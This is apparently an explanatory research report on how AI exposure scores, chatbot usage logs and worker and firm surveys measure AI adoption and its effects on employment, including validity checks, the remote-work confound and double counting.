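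The trend over time also depends on how researchers build the score. When they use raw shares of consumer conversations, the estimated fall in employment grows from 0.116 points with the first data release to 0.222 with the fifth. When Yin and Ogut instead put each release into Anthropic's observed-exposure formula, the estimated fall shrinks from 0.113 to 0.083 points.

### How chats end up under the wrong task

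Chatbot logs would give misleading occupational scores if the classifier assigned conversations to the wrong tasks, even if the users perfectly represented the workforce. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared task-level data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with a national survey in which workers reported which of their own tasks they used AI for. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

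They argue that much of the disagreement arises because O\*NET tasks combine an activity with its purpose in a particular job. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a clause is drafting a legal document, and a manager who asks for the same kind of help is preparing a report. The classifier has no information about the person's job, so it can usually identify only the editing. It assigned more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. It similarly assigned too many conversations to gathering information and designing computer systems. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey.

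The low correlations are weaker evidence of misfiling than the concentration of conversations in a few generic tasks. Because the logs count conversations and the survey counts workers, a programmer who starts fifty conversations a day counts fifty times as much in a log as someone who starts one, but the two count equally in the survey. The three logs also cover different users and sort conversations into different units, so they would disagree somewhat even if every conversation were filed correctly.

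Someone who asks for help with editing is editing, whether or not O\*NET lists that activity for their job, so the classifier isn't simply getting these conversations wrong. The error comes when researchers then infer the person's occupation from the activity. Bick and colleagues therefore suggest that chat data suit a classification based on general activities such as writing. The sources agree better on these activities, and writing is the most common one in both the ChatGPT data and earlier rounds of the survey.

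Assigning conversations to the wrong occupation's tasks can raise the scores of a few occupations and hide real use in many others. Suppose professional editors started 50 of the 1,000 editing conversations in a log, and lawyers, nurses and managers started the rest. If a study assigns all 1,000 to the editors' task, editors appear to use AI twenty times as much as they do. The other occupations lose conversations that belonged to their own tasks, and some of those tasks may fall below the minimum for observed exposure.

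Yin and Ogut treat misfiling as a distortion within occupations, separate from the selection between occupations that they study. But in this example, misfiling moves conversations from one occupation to another, so it also changes the platform ratio. Arts, design and media occupations, which include writers and editors, make up 10.4% of consumer Claude conversations but 1.4% of jobs. Some of that difference could come from people in other occupations using Claude for editing.

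*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* lists developing care or treatment plans for patients or clients as one of the most common work activities, with 1,617 conversations, or nearly 8% of the total. Some of these may come from care workers, but many probably come from people asking about their own health.

Knowing each user's job would help with both misfiling and platform selection. The classifier could file a lawyer's editing under legal drafting, and researchers could compare the users with the workforce directly. Anthropic has partly done this by linking its survey responses to samples of the same people's Claude sessions. However, with 9,700 respondents and about 800 occupations, the average is only twelve per occupation, and most occupations have fewer because so many respondents work in computing. The sample is large enough to compare broad groups, but too small to give each detailed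 occupation a reliable score.

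## What surveys of workers and firms show

Unlike usage logs, surveys include people who never use a chatbot and record each respondent's job. But their estimates of AI adoption in the United States in 2026 range from 16% to 53%, depending on who answers and how often someone must use AI to count as a user.

The table compares the Census Bureau's business survey with three surveys of workers. The 45.2% quoted at the start comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues run every quarter. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives results from a panel recruited by random sampling. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults.

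| Survey | Latest wave | Who answers | What counts as use | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | Firms, each counted once | Any AI in any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | May 2026 | Employed adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job, no period given | 45.2% |
| Northeastern University | Summer 2026 | Workers, including the self-employed | AI for work at least once a month | 45% |
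| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees aged 18 and over | AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees aged 18 and over | AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees aged 18 and over | AI at work daily | 16% |

AI adoption is clearly rising. In the Real-Time Population Survey, it went from 31.0% in November 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026. Changes from one quarter to the next are less informative because each wave has only about 3,500 employed respondents. The latest rise, from 43.4% to 45.2%, is within sampling error.

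### Counting firms and counting workers

Suppose an economy has 95 firms with 10 employees each and five firms with 1,000 each. Fifteen of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI. Half of the employees at those firms use it themselves, and a fifth of employees at the other firms use it through personal accounts. Surveys of this economy could correctly report three different adoption rates. The rate is 19% if every firm counts equally, 70% if firms are weighted by number of employees, and 41% if workers are asked whether they use AI themselves.

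The real figures from late 2025 are similar. The Census data showed that 18% of firms used AI, the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives found that 78% of workers were employed by firms that had adopted it, and the Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used it. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the surveys count different things and sample different firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees give about 90% of the responses to the Census survey but 38% of those to the executive survey. They make up 95% of US firms and employ 27% of workers.

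But weighting can't explain most of the gap between the two surveys of firms. Even weighted by employment, the Census rate is 32%, 46 points below the executives' figure. Allen suggests that people who fill in the Census form may think only of substantial uses of AI, because the question used to be about production. Senior executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Both explanations seem plausible, but nobody has measured how much either contributes.

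The person who answers a survey for a firm may also not know how its workers use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports results from the Census Bureau's AI supplement, which covers November 2025 to January 2026. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some workers used AI even though their firm had not formally adopted it. Weighted by employment, the share of firms where workers used AI rises from 23% to 41%.

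Even that 41%, the share of workers employed at firms where anyone uses AI for work tasks, looks too low, because 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said that they used generative AI themselves. For both figures to be right, practically everyone at those firms would have to use AI, and nobody anywhere else could. The comparison is imperfect, since the worker survey also includes government employees and counts use at any time. But 35% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week alone, so the people answering for firms probably overlook a good deal of use. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives report such high adoption. That is a good argument about the executive survey, but it doesn't rule out hidden use in the Census survey.

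Gallup asks employees about their employers as well as themselves. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 52% of employees used AI at work but 47% said that their organisation had integrated it. At least 5% of employees must therefore use AI without reporting that their employer has integrated it. One in five employees don't know whether their organisation has done so, so these users are not necessarily hiding their use. Gallup added "don't know" as an answer in the third quarter of 2025 and warns against comparing later results with earlier ones.

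By August, the share of employees who said their employer used AI had reached 49%. Gallup also describes this as 49% of US organisations, which is a different quantity. A company with 10,000 employees has 10,000 chances to appear in Gallup's sample but counts only once in the Census Bureau's 24.6%.

### How the wording changes the rate

Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms have suggested the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the contradiction to differences in the firm surveys' questions. The Census Bureau's old question covered only AI use in production, whereas the European Union's survey asks whether firms use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. Among European firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, and only 21% use it in production.

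In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The economists applied the European relationship to the United States, where 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34% used it for any purpose. Just before the Census Bureau broadened its question, the share using AI in production was 10%. The same method predicts from this that 45% used it for any purpose, but the Bureau found only 17% when it asked the new question.

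The wording clearly affects the measured rate, because adoption can't nearly double between two rounds of a fortnightly survey. Allen reports that the new wording raised the rate by 159% for manufacturers and 47% for professional services, which also fits this explanation if manufacturers use AI mainly in their offices. But the prediction was off by 28 points. The St. Louis Fed suspects that a list of specific technologies reminds firms of uses they overlook when asked a single general question. That may explain part of the error, but it is also possible that the European relationship doesn't hold in the United States.

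The switch to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 may break the series again, so a rise or fall after it may be weak evidence of what firms are doing.

Asking about generative AI instead of all AI also lowers the reported rate. In the executive survey, 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI, but only 54% were at firms that used large language models. The Real-Time Population Survey defines generative AI for its respondents and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Respondents may not count sentence suggestions in their email program as generative AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

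The time period a survey asks about affects the reported rate of AI use only modestly, unless the question is about daily use. In the Real-Time Population Survey for November 2025, limiting the question to the previous week lowered the rate from 41% to 35%.

### Ten tasks for each worker

An overall adoption rate can't be compared with task ratings. To measure use by task, Bick and colleagues added questions to four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. Together, these waves have about 13,900 employed respondents.

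Each worker first types a job title and chooses from a list of suggestions. If none fits, a program proposes the five likeliest occupations. The survey then shows the ten most important tasks that O\*NET lists for that occupation. These come from O\*NET's 2,040 detailed work activities, which are shorter and easier to read than its task statements. The worker ticks the tasks that are part of the job, then those for which generative AI regularly helps. For each task,

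adoption rate = workers who use generative AI for the task / workers who do the task

Chat logs can't supply the denominator.

On average, workers tick 4.7 of the ten tasks. Some respondents probably tick too few because they are in a hurry, but if the answers are roughly right, a typical worker does about half of even the most important tasks. That would conflict with the assumption behind exposure scores that everyone in an occupation does the tasks on its list.

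Adoption of generative AI is highest for reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, at 61% each. Nobody in the sample used it to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients. Among occupations, computer and information research scientists have the highest rate, at 87%, compared with 11% for fast food and counter workers.

Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80% of occupations have an adoption rate above 20%, but only about 3% of tasks have a rate above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. Occupations have higher rates than tasks because a worker who uses AI for any one task counts as an adopter. Suppose ten analysts all work on reports, data and slides. Four use AI only for reports, four only for data and two only for slides. The occupation's adoption rate is 100%, but no task has a rate above 40%.

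### How well exposure scores predict adoption

Bick and colleagues compared their adoption rates with six exposure scores. The table shows the share of the variation in adoption that each score explains, calculated as the square of their correlation. Only the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues are available for individual tasks.

| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
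|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 53% | |
| Eloundou and colleagues, tool weight 1 | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, tool weight 0.5 | 40% | 34% |
| Webb | 23% | |
| Eloundou and colleagues, tool weight 0 | 5% | 7% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% | |

The range of 5% to 53% across occupations in the paper's summary excludes the 2018 index by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which was designed for an earlier kind of machine learning and has almost no predictive value here.

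Direct exposure alone also predicts adoption poorly. The fit improves greatly when tasks that needed extra software in 2023 get full credit, perhaps because much of that software now exists. Half credit fitted Claude use best, but full credit fits the worker survey better, which is another reason not to choose the tool weight by how well it matches use.

Even the best scores leave about half of the variation across occupations unexplained. Bick and colleagues describe the decision to adopt as a comparison of gains and costs. A worker uses AI for a task if

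productivity gain > task barrier + worker barrier + remaining barrier

An exposure score estimates the gain on the left. The task barrier, such as a rule about confidential data, is the same for everyone who does the task. The worker barrier reflects a person's skills, experience and attitudes. The remaining barrier covers cases where someone finds AI easy to use for one task but not for another. Because the score leaves out these barriers, it can predict adoption badly even when it is right about what AI could do.

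The exposure score for prescribing medical treatments predicts an adoption rate of 26%, but the actual rate is 5%. Concerns about liability and privacy seem a likelier reason for the gap than technical difficulty. Many clerical occupations also have much lower adoption than their scores predict.

The largest underpredictions are harder to believe. Adoption is 61% among construction equipment operators, against a predicted 20%, and 49% among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, against a predicted 21%. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers in the underpredicted occupations tend to have more autonomy. This is plausible for chief executives, who are also in this group, but much less so for laundry workers. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and the largest errors will tend to be in occupations where the sample happened to be unusual.

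### Different workers, same task

An occupational score gives everyone in an occupation the same number, so it can't predict which of them use AI. Occupation explains only 18% of the variation in AI use between individual workers, after a correction for the number of occupations. The scores by Felten and colleagues and by Eloundou and colleagues (with full credit for tools) each explain 8% to 9%. Any occupation-level measure would miss the differences between workers in the same occupation, so this is not really a failure of the scores.

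Whether someone uses AI for a task depends far more on the person than on the task. Bick and colleagues find that the task explains 11% of the variation in use, and that adding education, race, sex and age raises this only to 13%. When they also account for each person's general tendency to use AI, the figure rises to 44%.

They suspect that part of this tendency is learned, because someone who has worked out how to use AI for one task needs less effort to try it on the next. Current users who were already using generative AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than those who were not, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks they do. But early adopters may use AI for more tasks because they are keener on it.

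A more careful test estimates each worker's AI use in their other tasks from how much other people use AI for those tasks. This removes the worker's own enthusiasm from the measure, which still predicts whether they use AI for the task in question. If the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI is 10 percentage points higher, the chance that they use AI for that task rises by 5 to 7 points. The test assumes that keen users have not ended up with more AI-friendly tasks than colleagues in similar jobs. That is questionable, since an enthusiast could easily volunteer for tasks that suit AI, such as data analysis. Still, if learning accounts for even part of the effect, adoption could keep rising in many occupations without any improvement in what AI can do.

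### Britain's longer list of tasks

The British Skills and Employment Survey, which Henseke and colleagues used for their index, has sampled people in paid work about every five years since the mid-1980s. Respondents rate the importance of up to 44 general activities on a five-point scale. The 2023–24 wave has complete task data for 5,784 workers.

The British survey asks all workers about nearly the same activities, so it can pick up work that falls outside the standard description of their occupation. The American survey chooses ten tasks based on a worker's assigned occupation, so a worker assigned to the wrong occupation sees the wrong tasks. But the British activities are much less specific, and five years is a long gap between survey waves when AI adoption can change within months.

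Henseke and colleagues report that a quarter of British workers, about 7.4 million people, used AI-enabled software in mid-2024. By early 2026, 36% of UK workers used generative AI at work, compared with 43% in the United States. The two British figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one includes any software with AI in it. Generative AI use probably rose by more than 11 percentage points, since some workers in the earlier figure would not have been using generative AI.

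### Hours, memory and small occupations

Most adoption rates count someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who uses it all day. The Real-Time Population Survey also asks about hours. In May 2026, workers spent 6.3% of all working hours using generative AI, which saved 2.2% of all working hours (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*). In a 40-hour week, that is about 53 minutes saved per worker when averaged over all workers, or just under two hours per user.

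The time savings in the Northeastern survey are very uneven. A third of workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them at least an hour a week. The 9% who report saving eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved.

These answers imply more total time saved than the Real-Time Population Survey does. Even if everyone in the 9% saved exactly eight hours and everyone else in that third saved exactly one, the average over all workers would be 58 minutes a week. The average of the answers must be higher, because many respondents will have reported more than the minimum for their group.

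Neither survey checks these estimates against measured times. Workers have to remember how long a job took with AI and imagine how long it would have taken without it, and the imagined time is easy to exaggerate. They may also adjust their answers to suit their employer. Allen notes that this bias has probably changed direction, from hiding AI use when companies worried about security to overstating it now that they want to look efficient. So although Bick and colleagues have good reason to think that respondents overlook some AI use, their adoption rates may not be a lower bound.

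Firms' answers also reveal little about how much they use AI. In the Census Bureau's supplement, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, but a count of functions doesn't show how much of the work in each one involves AI.

Surveys of this size include few people from small occupations. Yin and Ogut note that a single wave is often too small to give reliable rates for detailed occupations. Combining four waves helps, but 13,900 respondents spread evenly over the 867 occupations in the US classification would still be only 16 per occupation. Bick and colleagues use somewhat broader categories and leave out any with fewer than 20 respondents. With 20 respondents and a measured adoption rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points in either direction.

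## Do the scores measure exposure to AI?

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named after. The best exposure scores explain about half of the variation in AI use between occupations, but a score could do that without measuring exposure to AI. People who read, write and calculate at a desk use AI most, so a simple measure of desk work would also predict use.

Nobody can observe an occupation's true exposure, so researchers have to test the scores' validity indirectly. Scores meant to measure exposure should agree with each other (convergent validity), differ from measures of other things, such as education (discriminant validity), and predict whatever exposure ought to affect (predictive validity). *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applies these tests to ratings by language models.

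### Agreement between scores

*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) compared twelve measures that predate ChatGPT, including the indices of Frey and Osborne, Felten and colleagues, and Webb. On average, one measure explained only 11% of the variation in another, and the median was 7%. Some pairs were negatively correlated. For example, occupations that use computers more tended to have lower scores for exposure to software patents. The closest pair was Webb's AI and software scores, which come from the same method, but one explained only 49% of the variation in the other.

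The twelve measures were not all meant to measure the same thing, so their disagreement is not necessarily a failure. One is the share of workers with a bachelor's degree, and others cover robots and routine manual work. A score for robots should not agree closely with a score for software that reads and writes.

Newer scores agree more. Espinal Maya analysed eleven indices across 207 occupations with principal component analysis, which looks for the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. A single component, which Espinal Maya describes as general cognitive relevance to AI, accounted for 62%. If *k* indices all had the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share would be

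share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

With eleven indices, a 62% share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. The 11% average for the older measures corresponds to about 0.33.

The eleven indices include several versions of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. These versions differ only in how they count the same labels, so including them all raises the measured agreement.

A second component accounts for another 15%, and Espinal Maya interprets it as the difference between augmentation and substitution. Part of the evidence is that a new augmentation index correlates at 0.85 with Eloundou and colleagues' score at full tool weight, but only at about 0.2 with their score at a tool weight of 0. Espinal Maya treats the score at a tool weight of 0 as a measure of automation, but it counts any task that a language model alone could speed up enough, whether or not a person stays involved. The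 second component may therefore reflect which tasks need extra software.

Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because all the scores could be measuring the same wrong thing.

### Cognitive work under another name

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the most popular scores largely reflect how cognitive a job is. Across 773 occupations, Felten and colleagues' index correlates at 0.85 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.91 with one of manual ability. For GPT-4's 2023 ratings, the correlations are 0.70 and −0.83.

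The separate AI applications in Felten and colleagues' index also add little. One component accounts for about 88% of their variation, so occupations rank almost the same whether AI has improved at translation or at video games. The same problem appears in the wage data. Occupations with higher scores on either measure pay more, but when Rai compares occupations with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores pay less.

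Unlike the other two scores, Webb's patent score correlates only weakly with cognitive ability (0.13), and its link with wages does not reverse, so it passes the test of distinctness. It fails the test of agreement because its correlations with the other two scores are close to zero (0.03 and −0.03). Rai points out that its validity remains untested.

Some overlap between exposure scores and cognitive ability is expected, because language models work with text and numbers, and so do people in cognitive jobs. A score that gave roofers and translators the same exposure to language models would be wrong, even if it were distinct from cognitive ability. In Felten and colleagues' index, a large overlap is almost inevitable because the formula averages over human abilities. The overlap is a problem only if the scores contain no other information.

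Rai's figures allow a rough check. If *r* is the correlation between two scores, and *p* and *q* are their correlations with cognitive ability, the correlation that remains after holding cognitive ability fixed is

(r − p × q) / √[(1 − p²)(1 − q²)]

Felten and colleagues' index, which is based on crowd workers' ratings, has a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's ratings. Controlling for cognitive ability lowers the correlation to 0.70, and controlling for manual ability instead lowers it to 0.45. The crowd workers and GPT-4 therefore agreed about something that neither ability index fully captures. It could be exposure to AI or another feature of office work that they both associate with AI, such as time spent at a computer.

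Changes over time could show whether the scores measure exposure to AI or how cognitive a job is. A job's cognitive content barely changes from year to year, but AI's capabilities change quickly. Researchers could choose occupations with equal cognitive content and rate their tasks against the AI available at different dates. If the scores measure exposure to AI, the occupations whose scores rise most should see the largest changes in AI use and time spent on tasks, and only after the new capability arrives.

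Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025, updated November 2026) come close to this test in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*. They had three language models rate tasks for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Average exposure rose from 12 to 45 on a 100-point scale. The score for the earliest stage has almost no correlation with which occupations now use generative AI (−0.01), while the increase in score from chatbots to reasoning models has a correlation of 0.77. If the ratings reflected only the tasks' cognitive content, every stage should have predicted use about equally well.

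That is encouraging, but exposure also rose more in occupations with more educated workers. In the quarter of occupations where exposure rose least, 11% of workers have a bachelor's degree, compared with 63% in the quarter where it rose most. The language models also rated all four stages in 2026, when their training text could already have described who uses chatbots, so the comparison between equally cognitive occupations is still needed.

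### Remote work

Much office work can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work, rather than AI, explains most of the recent fall in junior hiring. Remote work makes it harder for firms to supervise new recruits and for recruits to learn from colleagues, which gives firms less reason to hire beginners.

Across 683 occupations, Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure ratings have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the share of job adverts that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021–22. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to test whether AI exposure or remote work better predicts the fall in the junior share of hires. When each score is used alone, a one-standard-deviation increase is associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points for AI exposure and 1.69 for remote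 work. When both scores are in the same regression, the falls are 0.41 points for AI exposure and 1.42 for remote work.

The AI estimate shrinks because the first regression had credited AI with part of the remote-work effect:

AI estimate alone = AI estimate with remote work held fixed + ρ × remote-work estimate with AI held fixed

Here ρ is the correlation between the two standardised scores. The published estimates imply that ρ is about 0.65 in this sample, since −0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42) = −1.33, almost exactly the original figure. About 70% of the apparent AI effect came from the overlap between the scores.

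Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later moved away from junior hiring by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more than firms with similar scores that had not advertised them. The study had no equivalent data on which firms used AI, so only remote work had the advantage of a direct measure.

This kind of regression can also attribute an effect to the wrong score if that score is less noisy. Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulating a world in which only AI mattered and adding random noise to the AI score. Even with as much noise as signal, the regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in only 4.8% of runs. But raters also make systematic errors, such as overrating all supervisory work. These are harder to deal with than random noise, and the simulation does not cover them.

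Other researchers have controlled for remote work with different data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records up to June 2026. Dominski and colleagues use the US government's monthly household survey, and Henseke and colleagues use British job adverts.

| Study | What the estimate measures | Without a remote-work control | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
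| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of new hires, per standard deviation of exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations against least exposed | −18% | −15% |
| Dominski and colleagues | Number of workers under 30, per standard deviation of the rise in exposure | −8% | −4% to −8%, depending on the control |
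| Henseke and colleagues | New job adverts, occupations three-quarters against one quarter of the way up the exposure ranking | Negative under all nine raters | Positive under seven raters and slightly negative under two; the average is not distinguishable from zero |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler identify junior workers from job titles and career histories, mostly on LinkedIn, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study uses workers' ages.

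The most informative occupations are those where AI exposure and remote work do not go together. Lawyers and family therapists can often work from home but have relatively low exposure. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have high exposure but, in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' classification, can't work from home. Among occupations that can't be done from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly where exposure was higher. Remote work probably explains some of what researchers have attributed to AI, but it can't easily explain this slower growth.

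### Unemployment and job projections

Frank and colleagues tested whether the older scores predict unemployment. They collected monthly counts of people receiving unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020, sorted by last occupation. They used these counts to estimate each occupation's unemployment risk, the chance that a worker in it receives benefits.

Each score explained little of the variation across occupations, states and months on its own. Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%, and the best, by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, explained 10.7%. Together, the scores explained 29.1%. Adding them to a model that already included education, skills, state and date raised the share explained from 57.9% to 76.2%, and the improvement held up on data that Frank and colleagues had not used to fit the model.

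They interpret the extra 18.3 percentage points as a sign that technology affects unemployment. It seems more likely that the scores capture other features of jobs that affect layoffs. The data include the start of the pandemic. According to Dominski and colleagues, unemployment rose then by about 16 percentage points in the quarter of occupations whose AI exposure later increased least, and by about 5 points in the quarter whose exposure later increased most. Any score that separates office work from other work would have helped to predict this difference, whether or not it measured exposure to AI.

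Official job projections provide even weaker support. They are only slightly linked to Anthropic's observed exposure, and that link shrinks by 45% when Yin and Ogut reweight the score to match the workforce. The 2023 task ratings on their own have no such link. Because the projections are forecasts, a match would mainly show that a score agrees with what the forecasters expect.

### The 19% gap among young workers

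The most prominent evidence from employment data comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, and divide occupations into fifths by GPT-4's 2023 beta score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

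Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and overall employment shows no widespread job losses. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring. It was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that young people's employment fell more in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where Claude mostly assists them. This is better evidence that AI had an effect than the gap alone, because a general decline in office hiring would not obviously differ between these two groups of occupations.

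The payroll study presents its findings as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's effect. The more exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, then lost that lead before ChatGPT appeared. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2% in the payroll data but 2.2%, and not statistically significant, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

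Education matters more than remote work in these data. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth from 18% to 9%. Rai's problem applies here too, because education is closely related to how cognitive a job is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may replace the knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

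Comparing occupations with similar education helps show whether the scores measure exposure to AI. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, but exposure made little difference where more than 70% have one. Dominski and colleagues find a similar pattern in the household survey. The number of workers under 30 without a degree fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure, while the fall of about 3% among young graduates was not statistically significant. Customer service representatives account for about a quarter of the overall estimate for workers under 30, compared with 2% for computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure rose most.

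The scores seem to reflect a real difference between clerical and manual jobs, but they are much less useful for identifying which professions young people are struggling to enter.

Other studies find little or no such effect. Dominski and colleagues cite Fairlie and Wu, who found no rise in unemployment among recent US graduates up to the summer of 2026, and several studies of Nordic administrative data that found little effect on young workers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' own reports of AI use to administrative records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

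The unemployment result may be consistent with the 19% gap. The US household survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so someone who never gets a first job in customer service does not count as an unemployed customer service worker. Reduced hiring can therefore shrink an occupation without raising its unemployment rate. The Nordic results are harder to reconcile with the American ones, although the labour markets differ in many ways besides AI.

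Studies also disagree about when the decline began. *You’re (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that hiring of young workers fell in more exposed industries as soon as ChatGPT was released, with some evidence of earlier changes around the start of the pandemic. An immediate fall is hard to attribute to AI doing the work, because firms had hardly begun to use it. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, dates the fall in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. However, the article reproduces a chart by Lambert and Schindler, who date the break to late 2022.

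*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also argues for an earlier start, but its data on graduates show a later change. Graduates whose first jobs had higher exposure found them sooner if they graduated between 2017 and 2022, but took longer if they graduated in 2023 or 2024.

### Whether employment can validate a score

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure scores and found similar results. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%, depending on the score. This makes the employment pattern look robust, but one of the five scores, the 2018 machine-learning rubric, explains less than 1% of the variation in which occupations use generative AI. Since even that score gives a similar result, the pattern can't be used to show which scores measure exposure well.

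More generally, the relationship between a score and employment combines three unknowns:

observed relationship = v × β + c

Here *v* is how closely the score tracks true exposure, β is the effect of true exposure on employment, and *c* is the influence of everything else correlated with the score, such as remote work. An observed relationship of −0.10 could come from a perfect score and an effect of −0.10, or from a mediocre score (*v* = 0.5) and an effect of −0.20. It could also come from a score that doesn't track exposure at all but happens to be high in occupations that are shrinking for other reasons. A relationship of zero is just as ambiguous, because AI might not have changed employment yet, in which case even an accurate score could have no relationship with it.

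Even the sign of β is uncertain, because exposure includes tasks where AI helps workers. A valid score could therefore be associated with falling, rising or unchanged employment.

Testing for a relationship before the technology existed gives some information about *c*. Dominski and colleagues compared late 2021 to late 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier and found no significant relationship between their exposure measure and the number of young workers. This makes a long-standing trend a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out something that began at about the same time as ChatGPT.

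AI use is a better test than employment, because people should at least use AI more for tasks where it saves time. Henseke and colleagues found that their index scores a British worker who uses AI above one who doesn't 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But they warn that public discussion of AI may influence both the ratings and workers' answers. For example, workers may recognise AI in software that helps them solve problems but overlook it in a grammar checker.

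The most direct test would be to time workers on a sample of tasks with and without AI. This test requires no knowledge of AI's effect on jobs, and it would give researchers an estimate of *v* that does not depend on β. They would still need evidence on *c* to separate AI's effect on employment from the effects of remote work or education.

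## Where the same thing is counted twice

Even a perfect measure of exposure could lead to a wrong figure, because it is easy to count the same job, conversation or person more than once. Counting partly exposed jobs as whole ones, crediting one conversation to several occupations, or adding up groups that share members can make a total too large. Double counting can also inflate confidence in a total without changing it, when studies that seem to confirm one another rely on the same source.

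### Whole jobs for parts of jobs

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a score of 0.5, all of it from tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up. A headcount with a cut-off of "at least 0.5" would include all 100 workers as exposed. But only half of their working time is exposed, which equals the work of 50 people. Exposure means that AI could halve the time a task takes, so the time saved would equal 25 jobs. Reading "100 exposed workers" as the amount of work AI could take over therefore overstates that amount by a factor of four.

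To estimate the amount of exposed work, multiply before adding:

exposed work, in full jobs = Σ (workers in the occupation × occupation score)

The result can also be larger than the headcount. Mouchel and colleagues give both kinds of figure for the 2023 ratings, by pay. Among the lowest-paid fifth of US workers, 4.7% are in occupations that score above 0.5 and so count as exposed. But the average score is 0.177, so the exposed work of every 100 of these workers adds up to nearly 18 jobs, with tool-dependent work given half credit. For the highest-paid fifth, the figures are 34% of workers and 50 jobs per 100 workers.

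A headcount treats every occupation above the cut-off as fully exposed and every other occupation as not exposed at all. With a cut-off of 0.5, this understates the total exposed work. The headcount is 36.2 million jobs, but the average score across the whole workforce is about 0.35, which is equivalent to roughly 46 million fully exposed jobs. With a low cut-off, a headcount overstates the total. The finding that 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed guarantees only that about 8% of all tasks are exposed.

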